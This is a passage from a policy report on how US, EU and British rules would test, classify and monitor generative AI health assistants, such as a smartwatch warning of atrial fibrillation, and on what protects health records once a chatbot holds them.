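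Companies would set the scoring method and passing scores in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. A grader could itself be a language model if it met the same standard, which would make large tests affordable. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, an older automated judge often failed to lower its score when an answer ignored part of a user's data. The FDA recognizes that public benchmarks also have problems. A model may have seen the questions during training, and the cases may not resemble real patients.

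The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show how the product performs in conditions closer to real use. To test a heart rhythm warning, a company could start with stored watch data from people whose later diagnoses it knows. It could then run the assistant silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the assistant's answers in real cases. The most demanding option is to follow real users over time, sometimes in a randomized trial. The FDA doesn't think every product would need this.

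Testing with people is especially important for consumer assistants. Bean and colleagues found a gap between what models can do by themselves and what people achieve with them, and benchmarking alone could miss that gap.

The silent test, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, is harder to run outside a clinic. In a hospital, doctors are caring for the patient anyway, so hiding the software's output does little harm. At home, the assistant may be the only thing monitoring the 52-year-old's pulse. If it detected probable atrial fibrillation and the company withheld the finding for the sake of the study, the user could have a stroke that a warning might have prevented. The study would need a rule for when to warn the user.

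In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the regulatory expert Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary helps, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs). Lenz thinks the more basic problem is the lack of advice on how to write the specification for a product whose outputs vary. This criticism is fair, because it is easy to specify that a detector should catch 90% of cases but much harder to specify a good answer to "Should I worry about my pulse?"

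Innolitics reports that, for questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The panel would usually be a tougher standard, so the choice could determine whether an assistant passes.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

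Innolitics supports relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells help with FDA submissions and has proposed its own monitoring methods, but the argument fits products whose models change several times a year. However, users may experience those failures before monitoring catches them.

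Reviewing samples of conversations would also miss many dangerous errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such an error, clinicians who read 1,000 random conversations have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Even if they saw one, they might not recognize it. For example, a reply that calls the 52-year-old's pulse harmless can look sensible until a hospital records a stroke four months later.

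Health assistants have an advantage over most consumer software because, if a user keeps their medical record connected, a later diagnosis can show that an earlier reply was wrong. A company could use these diagnoses to estimate how many cases its assistant missed, although the estimate would leave out users who disconnect or change clinics.

The FDA may not be eager to make the trade. Lenz notes that the agency has said in guidance that data collected after release could fill some gaps, but that it has been reluctant to rely on such data. The agency might also need new legal powers to carry out some of the monitoring ideas.

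After each update, a company could repeat its benchmark tests and use the original results as a baseline. Some changes might only need to be documented, while others might need FDA authorization first. The FDA could also agree to some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. But even if a company promises that any new model will match the old one's score on emergencies, it might not be able to list everything else that will be different.

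### Foundation models and agents

A wearable maker might build its assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic while knowing little about how the developer trained it or when it will change. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file, in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about training data, known weaknesses, results on health benchmarks and plans for notifying customers of updates. With the developer's permission, the wearable maker could then refer to the file in its own application to the FDA without seeing the contents.

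The master file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the wearable maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Their main incentive might be commercial, since device makers may prefer a model that makes an FDA application easier. Master files would matter less for ChatGPT's own Health feature, because OpenAI already has the information about its models.

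The FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation when they use outside tools, carry out several steps and leave fewer chances for a person to step in. An agent such as one of OpenAI's dots might one day notice an irregular pulse, decide that it matters, choose a test and book it. An error in the first step could affect all the others, and each step might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it alone. Asking the 52-year-old before booking would help prevent an unwanted appointment, but it wouldn't help if the agent had wrongly decided that no test was needed, because it would have no booking to ask about.

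### What the discussion paper leaves open

The FDA's discussion paper is not draft or final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA also does not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two scales do not correspond to the three legal classes of device, and that the FDA does not specify how much testing each part of the grid would require.

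For health assistants, the most important omission is that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, so developers may not know whether they have to meet these testing requirements. If OpenAI is right that its Health feature is not a device, none of these tests would apply to it.

The FDA could take years to settle on an approach. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned the agency's expectations from its decisions on individual products. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the new paper is meant to inform future guidance, but no draft guidance seemed to have appeared by early December 2026.

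### What the commenters want

The FDA asked for views on nearly every part of the plan and received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice by the October 19 deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, health care providers and device firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, drawing on feedback from foundation model developers, device makers and health systems, supports the two scales but wants clear criteria for placing products on them. It worries that a small change in how a company describes its product could greatly change the company's obligations, so companies would design products to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risks. The worry is justified, because the distinction between "your readings are unusual" and "you may have atrial fibrillation" already has this effect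 under current policy.

The Chamber also opposes treating every function for patients as riskier. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. Those two deserve different treatment, but the FDA's concern still makes sense when patients and doctors get the same advice, because a doctor is more likely than the 52-year-old to reject a bad suggestion about blood thinners.

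ATA Action, which lobbies for the American Telemedicine Association, also backs the two scales and wants the FDA to regulate what software does rather than the technology behind it. As Pennic (2026) explains in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, the group wants the FDA to compare an assistant with the care patients would get without it. In a rural area, patients might otherwise wait several months or get no care at all, so an imperfect assistant could still leave them better off.

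This is a good argument for tools that help people who cannot see a doctor. It is weaker for a product sold to everyone, because the same assistant might persuade someone with a good doctor nearby to skip a visit. A fair comparison would need separate results for users with and without easy access to care.

The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Other provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is strongest when the company can change the model without telling the doctor who uses it.

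Device makers have resisted broad monitoring rules before. In comments on an earlier FDA request about AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules cover monitoring after release and that new requirements could duplicate them, according to Healthcare Dive. That argument is more convincing for an algorithm that stays fixed than for a chatbot whose model someone else updates.

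The word "competence" also invites an objection about licensing. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. If the FDA declared a chatbot competent at triage, people might treat this as a kind of medical license, even though no state board could discipline the chatbot as it could a doctor. The AMA article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* sums up in its title a policy the association has adopted to set limits on AI in medicine.

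The Chamber dislikes the word because it implies human-like general ability. It wants the FDA to test assistants on defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024. According to RAPS, its members also wanted companies to state what a device is for, which patients it is for and where it will be used.

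The objection to licensing is partly about the word itself. The FDA would still be judging a product for its intended use, and a device maker could reasonably have to test most of the ten skills. The objection would be more serious if an assistant passed a broad exam and its maker then advertised it as being as good as a doctor. Approving assistants for defined tasks would reduce that risk, but it would not solve the original problem, since users can ask a general chatbot to do tasks that nobody has approved.

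### The TEMPO pilot

While it considers these comments, the FDA is already letting a few digital devices reach patients without the usual authorization through its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced in December 2025. For selected products, the agency uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not enforce the requirement for authorization before sale or certain rules on investigational devices. In return, companies must collect data on how their devices perform in real use and report it to the FDA.

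The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a payment model run by Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. ACCESS began in July 2026 and pays care organizations for measurable results, such as better-controlled blood pressure, rather than for each service. The FDA planned to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early risks such as high blood pressure and prediabetes; established conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression and anxiety.

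Limbic, one company in the pilot, offers therapy through an AI voice system. Medicare patients with depression have been able to use it since late August 2026, according to Innolitics. Nine months earlier, in November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical AI therapy device for depression. Members hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's oversight, RAPS reported. At that time, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for a mental health condition, according to Mondaq.

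TEMPO could produce the kind of evidence the monitoring proposals depend on, because care organizations in ACCESS measure patients' health as part of getting paid. TEMPO should be better at showing whether depression scores or blood pressure improve than at finding rare dangerous replies. A few hundred patients could easily use a system for months without encountering an error that would harm many people if the system had millions of users.

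A general chatbot such as ChatGPT does not fit the pilot. A company has to offer a device for one of the listed conditions, for use in care provided under ACCESS. ChatGPT answers questions about anything, and most of its users have no care organization checking their results. To join, OpenAI would also have to claim a medical purpose that it currently denies. The 52-year-old is too young for Medicare unless they qualify through disability or kidney failure, and none of the four areas is meant for warnings about atrial fibrillation.

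OpenAI or Microsoft could still build a narrower assistant for patients with high blood pressure and offer it to care organizations in ACCESS. If the FDA accepted it, the company would have to report how well it worked. The same company can offer a general chatbot to the public, say it is not for diagnosis or treatment, and report nothing to the FDA unless the agency decides the chatbot is a device.

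## How do European and British rules classify the same software?

Software that tells the 52-year-old they may have atrial fibrillation is a medical device in the European Union and Great Britain, as it is in the United States. The three systems differ in who checks the software before it goes on sale and how much a company can say about an irregular pulse before that check is required.

### Intended purpose in EU law

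The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, among other purposes. This "intended purpose" depends on what the maker writes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation, the maker's assessment of the evidence that the product is safe and works. One of the MDR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, states that general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being are not medical devices.

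The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of representatives of the EU countries, publishes the main guide to these terms, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which it revised in June 2025. The guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. It places fitness apps outside the device rules, but its examples of device software include a smartwatch app that alerts the user to irregular heartbeats to detect an arrhythmia.

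MDCG also states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. Low risk can put a device in a lower class, but the EU regulation still applies. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA's wellness policy covers products partly because they are low-risk.

The guidance treats searches similarly. Software that only retrieves records matching a request, such as last year's blood pressure readings, is not a device. A search that contributes to a medical purpose can be one, including a search that uses natural language processing. An assistant that looks through the record for anything that would support a suspicion of atrial fibrillation is probably doing this kind of search.

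Whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does, not on how it works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). A disclaimer might therefore carry more weight in Europe than in the United States, where the FDA can also consider a product's design and distribution. But a maker's advertising counts as much as its disclaimer, and a company that builds a feature to send heart rhythm warnings would struggle to describe its purpose as anything but detecting disease. A company has a better argument if its open-ended chatbot occasionally gives a diagnosis but was never promoted for doing so.

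### Classifying the warning

Suppose a company adds a feature that checks the 52-year-old's watch data every night and sends the message "Your readings suggest you may have atrial fibrillation." This software is a medical device because its purpose is to detect a disease, much like the smartwatch app in the EU guidance. That is true whether it runs on the watch or in the cloud. The company therefore has to work out the device's class.

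The MDR has four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Makers can assess most class I software themselves. For the higher classes, an independent organization called a notified body must check the product before the maker can add the CE mark and sell it, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains.

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class for software. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in:

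- class III, if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in someone's health;
- class IIb, if they could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery;
- class IIa in all other cases.

Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

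The nightly check monitors the pulse, but Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that MDCG reserves the monitoring provision for software that only monitors. A message about atrial fibrillation gives the user a reason to get an ECG and a doctor a reason to order one, so the check informs a diagnostic decision and belongs in at least class IIa.

It is harder to say whether the software belongs in a higher class. Read literally, Rule 11 could put almost any heart warning in class III, because a wrong decision about atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke. MDCG's guidance softens this with an international framework that considers how serious the condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision. The framework puts software that prompts the next test for a serious condition in class IIa, and software that diagnoses the condition in class IIb.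 The nightly message therefore fits class IIa if the ECG makes the diagnosis. However, the 2019 edition of the guidance put an app that analyzes a user's heartbeat and reports abnormalities to a physician who uses the information for diagnosis in class IIb, so a cautious company would prepare for that class. If the assistant also suggested a blood thinner, which can cause dangerous bleeding, class IIb or III would be more likely.

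Very little diagnostic software falls below class IIa. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, lists the few purposes that still justify class I, such as prevention, and gives the example of a cardio training app that recommends workouts. It also quotes a German expert group that predicted, when the rule was still a draft, that apps in particular would move into higher classes and need more clinical trials.

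Vaguer wording in the message does less to keep the software outside medical device regulation in the EU than in the United States, because the MDR has no equivalent of the four conditions in the FDA's wellness policy. If the company built the nightly check to find irregular heartbeats, leaving the words "atrial fibrillation" out of the message would not change its purpose. If the software only compared average heart rate with the user's baseline as part of a fitness program, the well-being exclusion would probably apply.

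### What the class requires

For a class IIa or IIb warning, the notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical documentation. The company also needs a clinical evaluation, which would have to show how many notifications are correct and how many cases the software misses among its intended users.

After release, the company has to follow a plan for collecting safety and performance data. It must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for class IIb, and it normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. A maker of a US wellness product can avoid these requirements. The notified body also has to approve substantial changes, which is awkward for a company that replaces its language model several times a year.

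### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. The atrial fibrillation warning needs assessment by a notified body, so it would be high-risk. Class I AI software normally would not be, because its maker assesses it alone.

The high-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation. Some of these overlap with the MDR, and the company can combine the two assessments. Human oversight is the least familiar requirement for a consumer product. A hospital can have a doctor check each alert, but the 52-year-old may be the only person available to check it at home.

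None of these duties applies to devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It delayed the deadline for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, and the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). That list includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. This could cover a chatbot that tells people whether to go to the emergency department, although the wording seems to be aimed at the emergency services' own systems.

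European Commission guidance could also make it harder for companies to rely on a narrow description of a product. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, AI that is part of a regulated product may be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. This would matter to a company that sold a cleared heart monitor with a chatbot attached and claimed the chatbot was only for conversation. The guidance would not by itself make a general chatbot a medical device.

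Even when a health assistant is not high-risk, its provider must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, but it did not defer the duty to disclose the AI (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator). These transparency duties do little for the accuracy of medical advice, and the 52-year-old would still not know how often the machine that called the pulse harmless was wrong.

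The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and these apply whether or not anyone uses the model for health. Developers have to document the model, publish a summary of the training content, have a copyright policy, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The duty to inform other companies resembles the master file the FDA has proposed for foundation models, but the file would be voluntary. The Omnibus did not change the dates for these duties, according to a timeline by SAIG.

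| AI Act duty | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model duties | The model behind a chatbot | August 2, 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any health assistant | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking generated text | Any health assistant | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 if already on the market |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Emergency patient triage | December 2, 2027 |
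| High-risk duties for devices | The atrial fibrillation warning | August 2, 2028 |

### The proposal to change Rule 11

The European Commission wants to put less software in the higher classes. On December 16, 2025, it published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025), which would rewrite Rule 11. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the current rule has put most medical software above class I, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions. The change could move significantly more software into class I, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*.

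A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk. That is reasonable, because under the current rule an app that helps someone adjust an exercise plan for mild back pain can need review by a notified body, just as a heart rhythm detector does. If the new rule follows clinical risk, software that warns of a disease that can cause a stroke should be among the last to drop into class I. The result would depend on the final wording and on whether regulators considered the harm from a false alarm or the much greater harm from false reassurance.

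If a lower class meant that software no longer needed a notified body, the software would normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act as well. Medical Device Network reports that the proposal would go further and remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk scope. The device rules were mainly written for products that stay the same. The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight address some of the problems that a changing model creates, though supporters of the proposal can argue that the MDR already requires most of the same work.

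The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It was still before Parliament in March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Covington did not expect any change to take effect before the end of 2026. The current Rule 11 applies until both institutions adopt a new text.

### Medical records and the European Health Data Space

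An assistant in Europe would also have trouble getting the 52-year-old's medical record, because the EU has nothing like the American networks that b.well and HealthEx use. The European Health Data Space, Regulation 2025/327, should make this easier by giving patients the right to see certain electronic health data immediately and for free, and to download a copy in a common European format.

As adopted in 2025, the regulation applies in stages. From March 26, 2029, the right covers patient summaries, prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines. From March 26, 2031, it also covers medical images, test results and hospital discharge reports. An assistant could therefore learn about the 52-year-old's high blood pressure and prescribed tablets two years before the right covers their lab results.

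The regulation does not give chatbot companies their own right of access. Patients can have their records sent to another health care provider, but to use them in a chatbot, they might have to download the file and upload it themselves. This is more work than signing in once to an American patient portal, and the uploaded copy would not update automatically.

A company that claims its wellness app works with electronic health record systems under the common European specifications must also label the app to show which kinds of data meet those specifications. This duty follows the same timetable, starting in 2029. The company issues the label itself, and the label covers data exchange, not the quality of the app's advice. An app could carry a valid label and still misinterpret the blood pressure readings it receives. If the assistant is a medical device, its maker cannot use the wellness label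 and must instead prove that the product meets the regulation's requirements for exchanging data and keeping access logs.

### The British position on chatbots

When Great Britain left the EU, it kept its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that came before the MDR, instead of adopting the MDR itself. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, as MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) AI Scribe Medical Device Qualification Guide* notes. The same assistant can therefore face different rules in Belfast and Liverpool.

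Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), addresses chatbots most directly in a blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considers a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if the developer makes no medical claims. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it toward medical purposes, or if its developer claims it can be used medically.

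Ordinary ChatGPT fits the first description. ChatGPT's Health feature is harder to classify because, despite OpenAI's disclaimer, building a feature to discuss medical records sounds much like adapting a model for medical purposes. The blog post is also from 2023, when the main question was what a chatbot might say about symptoms a user typed in.

Newer guidance deals with AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, from July 2026, the MHRA acknowledges that many scribes run on general-purpose language models. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that scribes intended only for transcribing and summarizing are not medical devices if a clinician reviews the text. According to MedDeviceGuide, the same summary software becomes a device if its maker markets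 it as guiding diagnosis and treatment planning. By analogy, a page that summarizes the 52-year-old's record for an appointment could stay outside the rules, but not if it is promoted as identifying the likely cause of the irregular pulse. The analogy is imperfect because no clinician reviews a consumer assistant's summary.

The older British rules have no equivalent of Rule 11, so they can also put the nightly warning in a lower class. Software that allows direct diagnosis, or monitors vital processes such as the heartbeat, is in class IIa, and much other software is in class I. A company could argue for class I because its message only suggests an ECG and does not directly diagnose anything. Class IIa is the better reading, because the software monitors the heart for disease. But if the company chose class I, it could declare that its product met the rules and register it with the MHRA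 without an outside assessment.

### What Britain plans to change

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in September 2025, identified this reliance on self-declaration as a weakness. Makers have put many AI products in class I by self-declaration, so regulators have a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, according to HTN. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that fixes this problem. In its research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

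The Commission published its report on September 10, 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its best-known proposal is staged authorization. A new model would first work under close supervision and strict limits, and would get fuller authorization once it had proved safe in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety record, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

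The MHRA has seen the need for monitoring in its own test program, the AI Airlock, where companies try out AI products with the regulator's help. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that a language model's behavior alone can cause a product built on it to drift from its intended purpose, and that people may check a system's output less carefully as they get used to it being right.

Staged authorization would suit hospitals better than consumer chatbots. One route would be for companies to work with health care providers that can show they are ready to use AI safely, but people use ChatGPT directly, without such a provider. In a survey that the MHRA (2025) cites, just under one person in ten named chatbots as the source they used most often for health and care. A reform that applied only to AI inside the National Health Service would miss those people, although a new definition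 of a device and a stricter class I could still cover the products they use.

The British government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not itself change the law, so for now companies still follow the 2002 regulations.

### What Europeans cannot use

Europeans cannot use the medical record connections in ChatGPT, Copilot Health or Claude, which the companies offer only in the United States. The launch announcements do not explain why, but device law and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, are plausible reasons.

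Heart warnings are already available in Europe. Apple has offered its CE-marked irregular rhythm notification there since 2019. Europeans can also type pulse readings into an ordinary chatbot and ask what they mean. A company that offers a device to people in the EU cannot avoid the MDR by running the service from California, because the MDR also covers devices sold online from abroad.

The table compares the three systems for the nightly message that the user's readings suggest atrial fibrillation.

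| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the warning a device function? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely class | II (moderate risk) | IIa, possibly IIb | IIa, though a maker could argue for I |
| Who checks it before sale? | The FDA | A notified body | An approved body, or only the maker in class I |
| A vaguer message that names no disease | The FDA would probably leave it alone | Depends on the software's purpose | Depends on the software's purpose |
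| Extra duties for AI in devices | None yet; the FDA is considering new tests | High-risk duties from August 2028 | None yet; the government has accepted the Commission's proposals |

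## What protects health records once an assistant holds them?

In the United States, who can see the health records an assistant reads depends mainly on who holds the data. Medical device rules are about whether software works safely and have little to do with who can see the records.

Suppose the 52-year-old's clinic orders a blood test, and the result suggests prediabetes. The clinic files the result in its record system, and the 52-year-old then connects those records to ChatGPT. The clinic and ChatGPT now each hold a copy of the result, and the law treats the two copies very differently.

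### From the clinic to the chatbot

HIPAA protects the result at the clinic. The clinic can use it for treatment, billing and running the practice, but usually needs the patient's written permission to sell it or use it for marketing. HIPAA also applies to the clinic's business associates, the contractors that handle records for it, such as a cloud storage company.

HIPAA also gives patients a right to their own records, which is how the result leaves the clinic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, issued guidance on apps in 2019. As JD Supra summarizes it, a clinic generally has to send records to the app a patient chooses, even if it has doubts about the app's security or what the app will do with them.

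Once the app has the result, HIPAA no longer protects that copy unless the app's maker is a covered entity or business associate, according to HHS's *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual’s request to transmit*. The clinic would not be responsible under HIPAA if the app was later breached. OpenAI says on its help page that Health "does not offer a Business Associate Agreement", the contract a company signs before it handles records for a covered entity.

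Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said that sharing records with ChatGPT would remove their HIPAA protection, according to The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. The copy that ChatGPT receives does lose that protection, but the clinic's copy stays under HIPAA.

The result may pass through an intermediary, such as HealthEx, on its way to the chatbot company. An intermediary that works for the patient rather than the clinic is usually outside HIPAA as well. If it fetches records through TEFCA, the federal framework for exchanging health records, its contract requires it to meet many of HIPAA's privacy and security standards. That contract does not automatically bind the chatbot company.

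A blood test result would keep its HIPAA protection if the clinic supplied the assistant. When a hospital uses a product such as ChatGPT for Healthcare under a business associate agreement, OpenAI has to follow HIPAA, and HHS says the hospital may also be liable if the software improperly discloses a record. The same company could therefore process the result under HIPAA when a doctor asks about it, but not when the patient asks about it using an assistant the clinic didn't supply.

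| Who holds the blood test result | Does HIPAA apply? | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic and its laboratory | Yes | HIPAA and state medical privacy law |
| An intermediary working for the patient | Usually not | Consumer protection law and any TEFCA contract |
| ChatGPT's Health feature | No | Consumer protection law, state health data laws and OpenAI's promises |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, under contract with a hospital | Yes | HIPAA and the contract |
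| Another app that ChatGPT sends it to | Usually not | Consumer protection law and that app's own terms |

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can take action against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If OpenAI told users that it did not use their lab results to target ads but did so anyway, the FTC could treat this as deception whether or not HIPAA applied.

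The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. It can seek fines sooner when a company breaks a specific rule, and one such rule covers health apps.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) requires companies outside HIPAA to tell people about breaches of their health data. It applies to personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual to manage and share. The agency amended the 2009 original to make clear that many health apps fall within this definition. ChatGPT's Health feature seems to fit it well, since it combines clinic records with watch data for the user's benefit.

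After a breach, the company must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, if the breach affects 500 or more residents of a state, the news media. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) put the penalty at up to $51,744 per violation.

The 2024 amendments also made clear that disclosing health data without the user's authorization is a breach, even if no hacker is involved. If an app maker sent the 52-year-old's blood test to an advertising network without permission, it would have to report the breach. But the rule covers only "unsecured" data, so a company would not have to tell anyone if thieves copied files encrypted to the government's standard and did not get the keys.

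GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, was the first company to face a case under the rule. It had shared users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to, and in 2023 the FTC fined it $1.5 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*. The second case, a few months later, was against the maker of Premom, an app for tracking ovulation. The company had shared users' health data with outside companies and paid a $100,000 penalty.

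The FTC could enforce the rule from February 2010 but didn't use it for almost 13 years. The penalties were also small by the standards of the companies that now run health assistants. Still, the two cases establish that secretly passing health data to advertisers can be illegal outside HIPAA.

The amended rule could face a challenge in court. The FTC adopted it by a 3–2 vote (Inside Privacy, 2024). Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented, joined by Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. The underlying law protects information that a health care provider has created or received, and the majority counted makers of health apps as providers. Holyoak argued that Congress used the term for businesses similar to hospitals and doctors, and that the FTC had exceeded its authority.

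The objection is much weaker for the 52-year-old's blood test, which came from a clinic, than for watch readings, which a doctor may never have seen. An FTC led by Ferguson could enforce the rule over a leaked lab result without contradicting the dissent, but it might hesitate if only watch data had leaked.

### State health data laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, was the first broad state law written for health data outside HIPAA. It covers information that a company can link to a person and that reveals their past, present or future health. A prediabetes result clearly qualifies, as would a company's inference from watch data that someone may have a heart condition.

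The law lets people see their data, find out which outside companies have received it, and have it deleted. The law also limits collection and sharing without consent, and requires a separate signed authorization before a company can sell the data. Washington residents can also sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its Health Privacy Notice that some information users give it may be consumer health data under both laws. A user in Seattle therefore has a legal right to have the blood test result deleted, while a user in a state without a similar law may have only OpenAI's promise to delete it.

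California's medical confidentiality law instead treats a business as a health care provider if it offers consumers software designed to maintain their medical information so that they can manage it. ChatGPT's Health tab comes close to fitting this description. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general chatbot and that its Health feature only explains records kept elsewhere, but the feature stores synced records and lets users browse them.

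### Does the law really leave the data unprotected?

Some critics overstate the gap. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) reproduces a passage from the website Startup Fortune, which points out that a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser and adds that OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint today".

No federal law requires OpenAI to get the kind of written permission a hospital would need. But OpenAI tells users it does not sell their data. If it secretly sold the 52-year-old's result, the FTC could accuse it of deception and, under the breach rule, of an unauthorized disclosure. The FTC fined GoodRx, which was also outside HIPAA, for much the same conduct.

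Geoghegan says OpenAI is bound only by its own disclosures and promises, and can change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, similarly said in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using, sharing and storing health data. This view is closer to the truth, at least under federal law, because the FTC can punish a company that secretly breaks its own rules but has much less power over one that openly adopts worse rules and gets users to accept them.

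Outside HIPAA, federal law gives patients no general right to see, correct or delete the health data a company holds about them. It also sets no general limit on how much health data an app may collect from an adult or how long it may keep that data.

### How OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI has changed its promises about health data more than once since January. The table compares the launch announcement with the company's statements in July and November.

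| | January | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are conversations that use health data used for training? | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Possibly, depending on the user's settings |
| Are health data used to target ads? | Not mentioned | No, and neither are conversations that use them | Synced data are not |
| Can chats outside the Health space use the data? | No | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission |

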